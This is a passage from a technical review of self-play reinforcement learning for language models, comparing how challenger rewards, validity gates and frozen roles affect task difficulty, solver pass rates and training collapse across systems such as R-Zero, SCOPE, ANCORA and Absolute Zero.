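Much of this disagreement probably comes from measurement. The scores that Huang and colleagues report for the first three iterations lie within about one point of each other, so a small change in the benchmarks could move the peak. Chu and colleagues used a wider set of benchmarks, including instruction following and creative writing, and stopped training as soon as the average for either checkable or open-ended tasks began to fall, which tends to give an early peak. They also measured the untrained Qwen3-8B at 45.44 on mathematics, compared with 49.18 in the original paper. The groups agree that R-Zero eventually gets worse.

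None of these reruns includes the solver's pass rate on current questions. The nearest evidence is the reproduction by Fan and colleagues, in which the questions became easier for every solver in the fourth iteration, the same iteration in which the 4B model declined in the original experiment. These were separate runs and may have differed in other ways, but they give no reason to attribute the decline to a sudden increase in difficulty.

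Li and colleagues measured pass rates for their own system, R-Diverse, which keeps R-Zero's target of 50 percent agreement but penalizes repetition more strictly. They took 200 questions from each of five iterations on Qwen3-4B and used GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The iteration-1 solver scored 55.0 percent on the first set and 41.0 percent on the harder fifth set, a drop of 14.0 points. The iteration-5 solver scored 50.5 percent on the fifth set, recovering 9.5 of those points.

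Each solver's accuracy on its own iteration's questions fell from 55.0 percent to 54.0, 51.5, 51.5 and 50.5 percent, while the held-out average rose throughout and reached 52.59. Such a fall is expected when a healthy loop settles at its target. The results also show that a solver can keep learning while the questions get considerably harder.

### A difficulty reward that ran for ten iterations

R-Zero's reward discourages questions that are too hard, but J-Zero's challenger gets more reward when the judge model gives the solver's responses lower scores. This kind of reward should be among the most likely to cause collapse.

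Qwen3-4B improved in each of ten iterations. Its average on checkable tasks rose from 44.91 to 54.38, and its average on open-ended tasks rose from 9.58 to 20.81. Qwen3-8B gained 7.9 and 10.2 points on the same measures. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones.

The way J-Zero selects tasks may explain why it didn't collapse. Once the challenger has trained, it writes a large pool of tasks, and the solver attempts each one several times. The system keeps the tasks on which the judge's scores vary most. If every response to a task is equally bad, the scores hardly vary and the task is likely to be dropped. The challenger can therefore earn a high reward for a hopeless task without the solver training on it. The challenger also gets only 5 training steps per iteration, compared with 15 for the solver. Chu and colleagues didn't test J-Zero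 with either feature removed, so it is unclear how much each one matters.

Chu and colleagues tested a version of their system with a fixed judge. In the full system, the judge also trains in each iteration, on pairs of responses where one should be better because of how the models produced it. With a fixed judge, the solver kept pace with the full system's solver for three iterations and then leveled off, ending 1.7 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues think the solver had reached the limit of what the judge could distinguish. The judge is a more likely cause of the plateau than overly hard tasks, because the challenger's reward formula was the same in both versions and updating the judge was enough to keep the solver improving.

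J-Zero's tasks probably did get harder. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the solver's answers with the challenger's on the same tasks, and preferred the solver's 87.9 percent of the time at first but only about 66 percent later. Since only the solver was learning to answer, its lead should have grown if the tasks had stayed the same. Chu and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to tasks on which both models struggle. However, they report no scores on current tasks, and such scores would be hard to compare across iterations because the judge changes.

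### A solver that overtook its challenger

*DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sets the roles against each other even more directly. It uses vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The challenger receives an image and writes one true claim and one false claim about it, and the solver decides whether each is true. The challenger's reward is the negative of the solver's, plus a bonus for keeping the two claims similar.

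The solver started behind, with an accuracy of about 40 percent, but improved steadily and settled at about 65 percent by step 2,000 of a 5,000-step run. This is the opposite of adversarial collapse, because the solver gained on a challenger trained to defeat it. The average over eight held-out benchmarks also rose on all four base models that Qiu and colleagues tried: by 1.1 points on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 1.4 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1.8 on InternVL3-8B and 1.6 on Gemma3-12B.

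However, the format makes collapse unlikely. A solver that guesses at random gets half of its yes-or-no answers right, so correctly labeled claims can't drive its pass rate to zero. The starting accuracy of 40 percent is suspicious because it is worse than guessing. Subtle claims that systematically mislead the solver could explain it, but so could wrong labels. Nothing checks that the challenger's "true" claim is true, and the challenger earns more when the solver rejects it. Some of the later rise in accuracy could therefore come from the solver learning to agree with the challenger's mistakes, although the held-out gains suggest that it also learned something useful.

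The reward also avoids most silent groups, where every response gets the same reward. Qiu and colleagues multiply +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one by a measure of how improbable the response was under the model, so rewards rarely tie, even when every answer is wrong. In an all-wrong group, though, the most confident response gets the highest reward, which doesn't help the solver find the right answer.

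In another set of experiments in the same paper, "win rates" were only 25 to 36 percent after 1,000 steps. The win rate measures how often the reward on true claims exceeded the reward on false ones, so these low figures do not contradict the rising accuracy.

### Search agents at several sizes

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The challenger starts from a document, follows a chain of up to four facts, and uses the last one as the answer. The label therefore doesn't depend on the solver's vote, although the challenger can still get it wrong. The challenger's reward is the same as Absolute Zero's, apart from a constant factor and a separate reward for correct formatting. With Dr. Zero's five attempts per question, the challenger's expected reward is highest at a pass rate of 1 − 5^(−1/4), or about 33 percent.

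Yue and colleagues report that the challenger's and the solver's rewards both started each new iteration lower than they had started the previous one, then rose during training. The solver's lower starting reward means that each new batch of questions was harder relative to its current ability than the last batch had been.

Over three iterations, the average held-out accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 30.4 to 31.9 and then 32.6 percent, while that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 36.6 to 37.2 percent and then fell to 36.0. Further iterations brought little or no improvement at either size.

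Falling initial pass rates followed by a plateau could be a mild form of outpacing. This is the best candidate outside R-Zero, but the evidence is weak. Nearly half of the 7B model's drop came from one benchmark, Bamboogle, on which its score varied by about 3.3 points between repeated evaluations. Yue and colleagues also describe a fault that gave the same text inconsistent token numbers across search steps. It occurred more often with the 7B model and made its training less stable. The 3B model may have plateaued because it had little left to gain, having already matched the 32.7 percent scored by Search-R1, a system trained on human-written questions.

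The 7B model's dip did not recur when Zhang and colleagues reran Dr. Zero on three Qwen3 models to compare it with π-Play. The table shows the total score over the same seven benchmarks.

| Base model | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 219.9 | 242.2 | 245.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 254.6 | 263.4 | 266.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 226.0 | 263.0 | 274.9 |

All three models kept improving, and the largest model gained the most in the third iteration. So the older 7B model or its training seems a likelier cause of the dip than Dr. Zero's reward.

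Yue and colleagues also adapted R-Zero to search and used it to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The trained model averaged 25.6 percent, compared with 32.6 percent for Dr. Zero. Of 500 sampled questions generated by the adapted R-Zero, 95.6 percent required only a single fact. This looks more like a challenger stuck on simple questions than one whose questions have become too hard for the solver, although a question about one obscure fact can still be hard.

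### Absolute Zero at two sizes

Absolute Zero provides a cleaner test because its labels don't come from a vote. Chae and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with it, but their evidence that the questions became harder comes only from the 7B model and its base. Nobody has shown whether the questions become too hard for a smaller solver sooner.

Entropy fell at both model sizes, though at different rates, and in both runs it stayed higher when the model was writing tasks than when it was solving them. The solving role is therefore more likely to run short of the varied attempts that GRPO needs.

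Chae and colleagues also measured how often at least one of k attempts at a benchmark problem succeeded. The trained models did better than their base models when k was small and slightly worse when k was large, though the latter difference wasn't statistically significant. Self-play seems to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, without enabling them to solve many new ones.

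If this holds generally, it suggests how adversarial collapse could happen. A solver that only becomes more reliable will eventually stop improving, while a challenger can keep writing more complicated programs. In Chae and colleagues' formal version of the solver's limit, self-play can't teach a solution to which the base model assigns zero probability. Language models assign at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in practice the limit applies to solutions too rare to appear during training. No published Absolute Zero run has continued long enough to show the challenger passing this limit.

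Changing the pass rate that the reward favors had little effect in Absolute Zero and Dr. Zero, whose original rewards favor harder tasks. When Chae and colleagues replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at a pass rate of 50 percent, final validation accuracy fell by 2 percent. When Yue and colleagues made a similar change to Dr. Zero on the 3B model, the average after one iteration was 29.5 percent instead of 30.4.

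### The runs side by side

The table below summarizes these runs. "Reward favors" gives the pass rate at which the challenger's reward is highest, and a dash marks an unreported figure. Pass rates are percentages, listed by iteration where possible.

| System | Base model | Size | Reward favors | Verifier or label source | Iterations | Pass rate on current tasks | Held-out trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
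| R-Zero (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen3 | 0.6B | 50% agreement | Majority vote | 4 | — | Peaks at 1, then falls |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 | 1.7B | 50% agreement | Majority vote | 4 | — | Rises, then falls |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 | 4B | 50% agreement | Majority vote | 4 | 59.0, 51.5, 50.5, — | Peaks at 3, then falls |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 | 8B | 50% agreement | Majority vote | 3 | — | Rises |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker | 3B | 50% agreement | Majority vote | 3 | — | Rises |
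| R-Zero | OctoThinker | 8B | 50% agreement | Majority vote | 3 | — | Rises |
| R-Zero, shared model | Qwen3 | 4B | 50% agreement | Majority vote | 4 | — | Peaks at 1, then falls |
| R-Zero rerun (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3 | 4B | 50% agreement | Majority vote | 5 | — | Peaks at 3, then loses nearly all its gain |
| R-Zero rerun (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3 | 8B | 50% agreement | Majority vote | 5 | — | Rises, then loses part of its gain |
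| R-Zero rerun (Chu and colleagues) | Qwen3 | 4B | 50% agreement | Majority vote | — | — | Peaks at 2, then falls |
| R-Diverse (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3 | 4B | 50% agreement | Majority vote | 5 | 55.0, 54.0, 51.5, 51.5, 50.5 | Rises |
| R-Diverse | Qwen3 | 8B | 50% agreement | Majority vote | 5 | — | Rises |
| J-Zero (Chu and colleagues) | Qwen3 | 4B | Lowest score | Trained judge | 10 | — | Rises |
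| J-Zero | Qwen3 | 8B | Lowest score | Trained judge | — | — | Rises |
| J-Zero | Llama-3.2-Instruct | 3B | Lowest score | Trained judge | — | — | Rises slightly |
| DUEL (Qiu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, Gemma3 | 3B and 7B, 8B, 12B | Lowest score | Challenger's own labels | 5,000 steps | About 40, rising to 65 (one curve) | Rises on all four |
| Dr. Zero (Yue and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 3B | About 33% | Answer from documents | 3 | Starts lower each time | Rises |
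| Dr. Zero | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 7B | About 33% | Answer from documents | 3 | Starts lower each time | Peaks at 2, then dips |
| Dr. Zero rerun (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3, Qwen3-Instruct | 4B and 8B, 4B | About 33% | Answer from documents | 3 | — | Rises on all three |
| π-Play (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3, Qwen3-Instruct | 4B and 8B, 4B | Low, above zero | Answer from documents | 3 | 57.1, 57.3, — (one model) | Rises, but the 4B base model levels off |
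| Absolute Zero (Chae and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder | 3B | Low, above zero | Python interpreter | — | — | Ends above base model |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7B | Low, above zero | Python interpreter | — | — (falls for a fixed solver) | Ends above base model |

None of these runs shows the full sequence of adversarial collapse, in which tasks get harder, pass rates fall and the solver stops learning. R-Zero on Qwen3-4B comes closest, because its questions got harder faster than its solver improved. But that measurement ends at iteration 3, before the held-out score fell, and the solver in R-Diverse kept improving despite a similar imbalance.

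Held-out performance declined in eight runs for which the pass rates needed to explain the decline are missing. Seven are R-Zero runs that rely on majority votes, and the eighth is a Dr. Zero run with a small decline. The 15-iteration run by Wang, Li and colleagues adds another R-Zero decline. Because this evidence mostly concerns R-Zero and its majority-vote labels, it can't show how often self-play collapses in general. It also can't rule out collapse, since pass rates are missing for the iterations in which R-Zero got worse.

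We can only partly separate the effect of model size from that of model family. Within Qwen3, larger models did better under R-Zero: the 0.6B model peaked first, the 4B model lasted longer, and the 8B model kept more of its gain. But each result comes from one or a few runs, and in Dr. Zero the 7B model dipped while the 3B model improved.

Family seems to matter more than size for the early gains. After three iterations of R-Zero, the Qwen3 models had gained 3.4 to 3.8 points more than the OctoThinker models of similar size, while the two sizes within each family differed by a point or less. Llama's small gain in J-Zero also suggests this, but that model had already been trained to follow instructions, and the Qwen3 models in the experiment had not. Instruction training can matter about as much as size. In the Dr. Zero rerun, the instruction-trained Qwen3-4B finished 21 points above the ordinary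 4B model in total score, and the 8B model finished 30 points above the ordinary 4B.

All eight declines occurred in Qwen models. The OctoThinker runs stopped at iteration 3 while their scores were still rising, so they can't show whether or when a different family would decline. Continuing the 3B and 8B OctoThinker runs, and testing every saved solver on every iteration's questions, would help separate the effects of model size and model family.

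## Experiments that change one role at a time

A full training run changes both the challenger and the solver, so a falling pass rate can have several causes. Some researchers have therefore stopped one role from learning, or changed its reward, while leaving the rest of the system unchanged. If the pass rate falls because training the challenger makes the tasks too hard, freezing the challenger should prevent the decline, and if the pass rate still falls, something else is responsible.

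### A frozen challenger in SCOPE

In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues trained models on open-ended tasks such as summaries, plans and long answers. The challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. The solver doesn't see the article and has to search for what it needs. A third copy of the base model, which never trains, acts as the judge. It reads the article, lists specific requirements for a good response, and marks which ones each response meets.

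A response's score is the share of requirements it meets, so an average of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the attempts succeed. The challenger gets the highest reward when the solver's average score is 0.5, and the solver trains only on tasks where that average is between 0.2 and 0.8.

All three base models, already trained to follow instructions, improved in each of three iterations. Average scores over eight benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.7 to 43.1 for Qwen3-8B, and from 30.7 to 38.5 for OLMo-3-7B, which is from a different model family. In a longer run, Qwen3-8B reached 44.8 after six iterations, but the gain per iteration shrank from 2.0 points to 0.4.

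Kwan and colleagues then froze Qwen3-8B's challenger after the first iteration and kept training the solver on new tasks the frozen challenger generated. In two other experiments, they removed either the quality checks on tasks or the solver's penalty for long answers. The untrained model's benchmark average was 37.7.

| Version | Benchmarks, iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Score on current tasks, iteration 3 |
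|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 0.48 |
| Challenger frozen after iteration 1 | 39.7 | 39.9 | 40.5 | 0.71 |
| No quality checks | — | — | 37.4 | — |
| No length penalty | — | — | 32.8 | — |

By the third iteration, the solver trained with the frozen challenger did worse on the benchmarks than the one whose challenger kept learning. It still scored much higher on its own tasks, so those tasks must have been easier for it. This is good evidence that training the challenger makes the tasks harder. The harder tasks helped here, as the solver gained 3.4 points after the first iteration when the challenger kept learning and only 0.8 when it didn't.

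In the full system, the score on current tasks fell from 0.53 to 0.50 and then 0.48, staying close to the challenger's target while benchmark scores kept rising. Qwen2.5-7B scored below 0.5 throughout training, yet it gained more on the benchmarks than either of the other models.

Freezing a challenger also limits the variety of its tasks, which could account for some of the lost improvement. Kwan and colleagues tested variety separately by removing one of the four task types at a time. The final average fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points, depending on the type removed, compared with 2.6 points for freezing the challenger. The score of 0.71 shows that the frozen challenger's tasks had become too easy, but not how much of the loss this caused.

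### Declines at a moderate difficulty

SCOPE's quality checks require each task to be about the source article and to refer to things the solver can find. Without these checks, the system did about as well as the full version for two iterations, but its score fell to 37.4 in the third, slightly below that of the untrained model. The solver still got moderate scores on the challenger's generic tasks, so those tasks earned the difficulty reward even though the solver learned little from them.

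Removing the length penalty, which changes only the solver's reward, did more damage. The judge tends to favour longer answers. Without the penalty, the solver shortened its reasoning to leave more room for the visible answer, and training eventually collapsed. The benchmark average of 32.8 was 4.9 points below the untrained model's.

Freezing the challenger slowed improvement, while two changes unrelated to making tasks harder left the model worse than before training. These results come from a single base model, but they suggest that a late drop in benchmark scores doesn't necessarily mean the tasks were too hard.

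### Other systems with frozen challengers

Other experiments also support continuing to train the challenger. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), freezing the challenger lowered the solver's scores across models and benchmarks. The paper attributes this to questions that stop becoming harder or more varied, soon leaving the solver little to learn from them. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, leaving the challenger untrained also hurt performance, though less than leaving the solver untrained.

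Training against a frozen challenger can make a solver worse, as well as slow its improvement. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) reports that search agents improved only slightly with a frozen challenger and got worse on some benchmarks that require combining several facts. When the frozen challenger was Qwen2.5-3B-Base, which follows instructions less reliably, its poor tasks could lower the solver's performance. A frozen challenger can't learn to make its tasks steadily harder, so increasing difficulty doesn't explain these declines.

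In a different version of the experiment with SSR, Wei and colleagues trained the model only to repair bugs, using a fixed collection from earlier self-play runs. They had already removed duplicates and invalid or unsolvable bugs. The model still did worse than one trained by full self-play.

Wei and colleagues give two reasons. The fixed collection couldn't change as the model improved, and the model missed the practice that comes from planting bugs, such as finding the relevant tests and working out how to break a program in a meaningful way. Because one model plays both roles in SSR, using a fixed collection also takes away this practice, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

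They also varied the challenger's instructions. When they only asked for bugs, the challenger tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned the least. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing in changes based on the project's history worked best. At this size, trivial tasks seem to have been a bigger problem than tasks that were too hard.

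Removing the solver's results from SSR's challenger reward made little difference. This can be reconciled with the SCOPE result because SSR's challenger kept training and shared its parameters with the solver. The bugs it produced could therefore change as the solver improved, even without a reward for difficulty.

### Training only the challenger

If a challenger learns and its solver doesn't, the tasks could become too hard for the solver. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) tested this with a three-billion-parameter coding model that plays both roles. Each task is a specification for a program in Verus, a tool for proving that Rust code does what it should. The challenger writes the specification, the solver writes the program and its proof, and a compiler accepts or rejects the result.

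The original model solved only 0.4 percent of Dafny2Verus, the main benchmark, so Yang first fine-tuned it on verified examples, which raised its score to 26.6 percent. Full self-play then raised it to 81.5 percent. The challenger's tasks started from the benchmark's own specifications, so this isn't strictly a held-out score.

The two roles share all their parameters, so Yang couldn't freeze either one completely and instead left one role's contribution out of each update. When only the solver's attempts counted, the model stayed close to full self-play at first, scoring 36.9 percent against 38.6 at step 99. It levelled off by step 300 and was 14.4 points behind full self-play at step 499. When only the challenger's tasks counted, the tasks became unsolvable or trivial, and the benchmark score fell below its starting value of 26.6 percent by step 400. Each curve comes from a single run.

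In the second result, the score most likely fell because training the shared model to write tasks damaged its ability to solve them. The fall looks like adversarial collapse, but the experiment had already stopped the solver from learning, so hard tasks can't have been what stopped it. A lack of solver training alone can't explain the fall either, since an unchanged model would have stayed at 26.6 percent. Wei and colleagues saw something similar in SSR, where training the model only to plant bugs made it worse at repairing them.

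What happened to Yang's tasks is more informative. The challenger earned a reward of 1 if exactly one of the solver's eight attempts succeeded, and 0 otherwise. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the challenger's chance of a reward is

8p(1 − p)⁷

which peaks at a pass rate of one in eight. This is a harder target than in SSR or Absolute Zero, but unsolvable tasks still earn nothing. With no solver training to keep up with, the challenger should have found the target easier to hit. Instead, its tasks drifted to both extremes. Its reward evidently failed to control the difficulty, possibly because every update to the challenger also altered the solver.

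Yang suggests another way a shortage of successes could do harm. AdamW, the algorithm that applies the updates, keeps a running average of recent ones, so it keeps changing the model in roughly the same direction for about ten steps after the last useful signal. If successes are rare, each update also rests on very few examples and may point in a poor direction. All-fail groups might then harm the model as well as waste time. Yang presents this mechanism as plausible but doesn't claim to have proved that it caused the collapse.

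Another long ANCORA run failed in a way that a difficulty measure would not have detected. The share of valid specifications fell from 61 to 8 percent, mostly because the challenger began writing program code and leaving out the clause that states what the program must achieve. The remaining valid tasks also got easier, and the solver's pass rate on them rose from 40 to 82 percent.

### A reward that favours hopeless tasks

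Yang also compared three challenger rewards, starting from the same model and the same 234 specifications. This comparison tests more directly whether rewarding difficulty causes collapse, because one of the rewards is highest for tasks the solver never passes. The middle columns show the reward when the solver passes none, one or four of its eight attempts.

| Challenger's reward | None pass | One passes | Four pass | Benchmark result |
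|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one success | 0 | 1 | 0 | 62.2% at step 1,199 |
| 4p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | Levelled off near 58% |
| e^(−8p) − e^(−8) | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.02 | Reached 54%, fell to 17.3%, then recovered to about 35% |

The run that collapsed was the one whose reward favoured tasks the solver could not solve, as the theory predicts. The system checked the format and syntax of every specification, but a task could pass those checks and still be too hard for the solver.

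However, as with R-Zero, a shortage of successes alone should have made accuracy plateau, but this solver's accuracy dropped from 49.9 to 17.3 percent around step 699. The updates also became much larger at that point, although a model with almost nothing to learn from should have been changing less. The hard tasks may have started the decline, but something must also have damaged what the model already knew. One possible cause is the challenger's updates, since the two roles share parameters. The published curves cover benchmark accuracy and update size but not the pass rate on current tasks, so they aren't enough to identify the cause.

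The pattern also didn't hold in Yang's later experiments, which used other settings. Runs with each of the three rewards could stay stable for a long time or collapse, and 4p(1 − p) sometimes did better than the reward for exactly one success. A reward for hopeless tasks may raise the risk of collapse, but the matched comparison had only one run per reward, which is too few to estimate by how much.

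### Puzzles that a program can check

Such experiments are easy to run with Countdown, the number puzzle introduced earlier, because a program can check any answer and a brute-force search can determine whether a puzzle has a solution. Three student reports from Stanford's reinforcement learning course use it to study self-play. Their solvers have only half a billion parameters, and most of their results come from single training runs, so the reports are more useful for showing how a system can fail than for estimating how often it does.

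Allen and Stäblein, who reported the two opposite failures described earlier, used RLOO, a method that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. They tested each model on 50 puzzles, with 16 attempts per puzzle. The last column shows the share of successful attempts.

| Run | Challenger's learning rate | Penalty for drifting from the original model | Fixed puzzles in the solver's training | Pass rate on the challenger's puzzles | Test score |
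|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.0000005 | 0.02 | None | — | 34.5% |
| Aggressive | 0.00001 | 0.001 | None | Close to 100% | — |
| Anchored | 0.000001 | 0.02 | Half | 17% on steps with usable puzzles | 51.5% |
| Anchored, corrected | 0.000001 | 0.02 | Half | Around the 40% target, then near zero for about 25 steps | 45.5% at step 40 |

The model scored 24.4 percent before reinforcement learning and 54.7 percent after ordinary training on a fixed set of puzzles. No self-play run beat ordinary training, though the anchored run came close with about a sixth as many training samples.

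The aggressive run produced easy puzzles and the anchored run produced hard ones, but the runs differed in more than the size of the challenger's updates. The aggressive run gave the challenger a fixed reward for any puzzle with a pass rate between 5 and 75 percent. The anchored run gave the highest reward for a pass rate of 40 percent and also trained the solver on fixed puzzles. Any of these differences could have affected the difficulty, so the two runs don't show that larger updates make puzzles easier.

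The puzzles in the anchored run were also too hard for a reason largely unrelated to competition between the models. The challenger wrote 16 puzzles per step, and the few that had solutions tended to be difficult. The batching fault described earlier rounded the number of solvable puzzles down to a multiple of eight, so the challenger learned nothing from a step with fewer than eight solvable ones.

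Allen and Stäblein corrected the fault by filling the gaps with fixed puzzles instead of discarding the challenger's puzzles. They kept the main settings the same, so this comparison comes closer to changing one thing at a time. The pass rate on the challenger's puzzles rose and began to fluctuate around the 40 percent target. The challenger could evidently adjust the difficulty once it received rewards regularly, which suggests that the missing feedback had kept the puzzles too hard.

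The corrected run then produced the event in these studies that most resembles adversarial collapse. At about step 56, the solver's reward and its pass rate on the challenger's puzzles both fell nearly to zero. They stayed there for about 25 steps and had recovered by step 85. The test score didn't recover, and was 36.2 percent near step 99, down from 45.5 percent at step 40.

Harder puzzles alone probably don't explain the solver's near-zero reward. Half of its training puzzles came from the fixed set, which the challenger couldn't make harder. If the reported reward covers the whole batch, the solver must also have been failing on puzzles at its usual level, which suggests that the solver itself had deteriorated. Even a wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.1, before a deduction for length, so a reward near zero suggests that many answers were malformed or very long. Allen and Stäblein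 think the fixed puzzles may have helped the solver recover.

The aggressive run doesn't give clear evidence that easy puzzles harm the solver either. On the test, the solver never solved 19 of the 50 puzzles and solved another 19 at least 12 times out of 16, which looks like a loss of variety. But Allen and Stäblein tested that run with a shorter limit on answers, and in 269 of the 271 failures, the solver reached the limit before giving an answer.

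In *Multimodal LLM Self-Play*, Dandeboyina (2026) took control of difficulty away from the challenger. Two challengers wrote puzzles with a set number of operands, and two solvers each made four attempts at every puzzle. A rule added an operand when the average pass rate for a challenger's puzzles rose above 70 percent and removed one when it fell below 20 percent. The models learned by imitating their successful outputs, without reinforcement learning.

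Over 100 rounds, the average pass rate rose from about 16 percent in the first five to about 50 percent in the last five. One challenger's puzzles started with four operands, dropped to two within five rounds, had three for most of the run, and returned to four near round 85. This rule made collapse unlikely because it lowered the difficulty whenever the solvers struggled.

However, the rule responded to every kind of failure in the same way. In an early version, a badly worded prompt led the solvers to leave out the tags around their answers, so every answer scored zero. The rule then reduced the puzzles to the minimum number of operands, although difficulty had not caused the failures. The final pass rates are also hard to interpret. There was no held-out test, and the system checked the format of the challengers' puzzles but not whether they could be solved. Some of the rise in pass rates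 could therefore come from a larger share of solvable puzzles.

In *Adversarial Co-evolution of a Difficulty Judge and an LLM Generator*, Ravichandiran checked every generated puzzle for a solution. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought the solver to 62.1 percent on 50 test puzzles. In one experiment, Ravichandiran trained that solver for another 150 steps on a mix of puzzles, three quarters of which had four numbers. Every 25 steps, the system replaced the four-number puzzles with ones the solver passed less than 30 percent of the time, starting with the hardest.

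This deliberate attempt to keep the puzzles hard didn't cause a collapse. During training, the solver's pass rate on four-number puzzles dipped to about 28 percent and then rose to about 35 percent. The final test score was 56.4 percent, or 59.1 percent with a gentler mixture. Both are close enough to 62.1 percent that the difference could be chance.

The test score was much lower, at 34.3 percent (95 percent interval 27 to 42), when a language model wrote the four-number puzzles. Every puzzle had a solution and the generator never trained, so neither unsolvable puzzles nor a challenger learning to defeat the solver can explain the drop. The puzzles could still have been too hard, because the generator's examples came from those the solver was failing. But the solver found at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 76 percent of test puzzles, compared with 84 percent after ordinary training,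 so it had mostly become less reliable on puzzles it could still solve. Ravichandiran attributes this to instability in training on the generated puzzles.

### The missing comparison of speeds

Adversarial collapse depends on how fast the challenger changes relative to the solver, but freezing a role tests only the extreme case in which that role doesn't learn. The relative speed varies between systems. SCOPE gives each role 20 training steps per iteration, while Yu and colleagues gave the solver twice as many steps as the challenger and J-Zero gives it three times as many. These systems also differ in their tasks, rewards and sources of labels, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of speed.

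A better experiment would start several runs from the same separate challenger and solver models and change only the number of challenger steps per iteration, perhaps 5, 20 and 80. A program would supply the answers, and the researchers would test every saved solver on every iteration's tasks. If the challenger can make tasks harder faster than the solver can learn, the runs with more challenger steps should have more all-fail groups on valid tasks, and their solvers should stop improving sooner.

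The researchers could then freeze the challenger after a collapse had begun and return the solver to tasks from an earlier iteration. A solver held back only by difficulty should start learning again. If it kept getting worse, or failed on tasks it used to pass, the difficulty of the tasks would not fully explain the collapse. Kwan and colleagues froze their challenger before a collapse had begun, so their experiment shows what happens when tasks stop getting harder, but not whether a solver that had already fallen behind would then recover.

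## Experiments that admit or reject invalid tasks

When Kwan and colleagues removed SCOPE's quality checks, the model ended up slightly worse than before training, although its tasks were only moderately difficult. Pu, Weng and colleagues tested such checks more thoroughly in *Survive or Collapse*. They switched a validity gate on and off and varied how they rewarded each role, but they always rewarded the challenger for difficulty. If rewarding difficulty were enough to cause adversarial collapse, training should have failed even with the gate on.

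### A Python task and a simpler twin

The experiments start from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the code builds on Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues. In the main task, the challenger writes a Python program and the solver predicts its output. The gate runs each program twice, with a ten-second limit, and rejects any program that crashes, exceeds the limit or gives two different results. The second run is needed because a program that uses random numbers may have no single right answer.

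The second task uses a miniature language that rules out such ambiguity. It has 15 operators, and every expression takes two integers, x and y, and returns one integer. For example, MAX(x, NEG(y)) returns 3 when x is 2 and y is −3. An expression can still fail on some inputs, so the gate runs it on all 25 pairs of integers from −2 to 2. DIV(x, y) fails this test because it divides by zero when y is 0.

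Training runs for up to 700 steps, and GRPO compares 16 responses to each prompt. The task pool starts with 32 programs or 24 expressions and grows as the challenger's accepted tasks enter it. The solver trains on a mixture of recent and older tasks.

### Seven combinations of rewards and gate

Each role has two possible rewards. The solver is rewarded either for predicting the true output or for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The challenger's reward increases either with how often the solver gets the true output wrong or with how much the solver's attempts disagree.

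Pu and colleagues tested three combinations with the gate and all four without it. The table shows accuracy on held-out tasks after training. For the small language, the held-out tasks are 150 of the more deeply nested expressions.

| Gate | Challenger judges difficulty by | Solver earns reward for | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | — | — | About 14% | About 53% |
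| On | Three combinations of rewards | Three combinations of rewards | 67–71% | About 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | Below 1% | About 53% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | Below 1% | About 53% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | Below 1% | Below 53% |
| Off | Agreement | Agreement | Below 1% | 18% |

Accuracy on Python rose about fivefold with the gate on, even when neither role's reward used the true output. Every run without the gate lost almost all its initial ability. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward they tested can replace it.

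The small language supports the second claim less well, because only the solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed. Pu and colleagues explain that an interpreter with unambiguous outputs makes the gate redundant when the solver learns from true outputs. But in that case the ungated runs should have improved as much as the gated ones, and they stayed near 53 percent. With 150 expressions, a score has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could explain the difference between 53 and 60 percent but not the fall to 18 percent.

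### Two ways to fail without a gate

The contrast between the two tasks points to two separate failures. In Python, even solvers rewarded for the true output collapsed. Ambiguous programs probably caused this, since the failure disappeared in the small language. When a program prints a random number, GRPO reinforces lucky guesses, as with the random tests described earlier. Training on these tasks damaged the model, because accuracy fell from 14 percent to below 1 percent, whereas tasks that gave no training signal would have left it unchanged.

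The other failure comes from rewarding the solver when its attempts agree. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had proposed this reward for training without answer keys, because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single attempt. But the solver can earn the reward by making its attempts more alike, whether or not they are right. Pu and colleagues therefore track the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its accuracy. If 14 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and the other two are right, agreement is 87.5 percent, accuracy is 12.5 percent, and the gap is 75 points.

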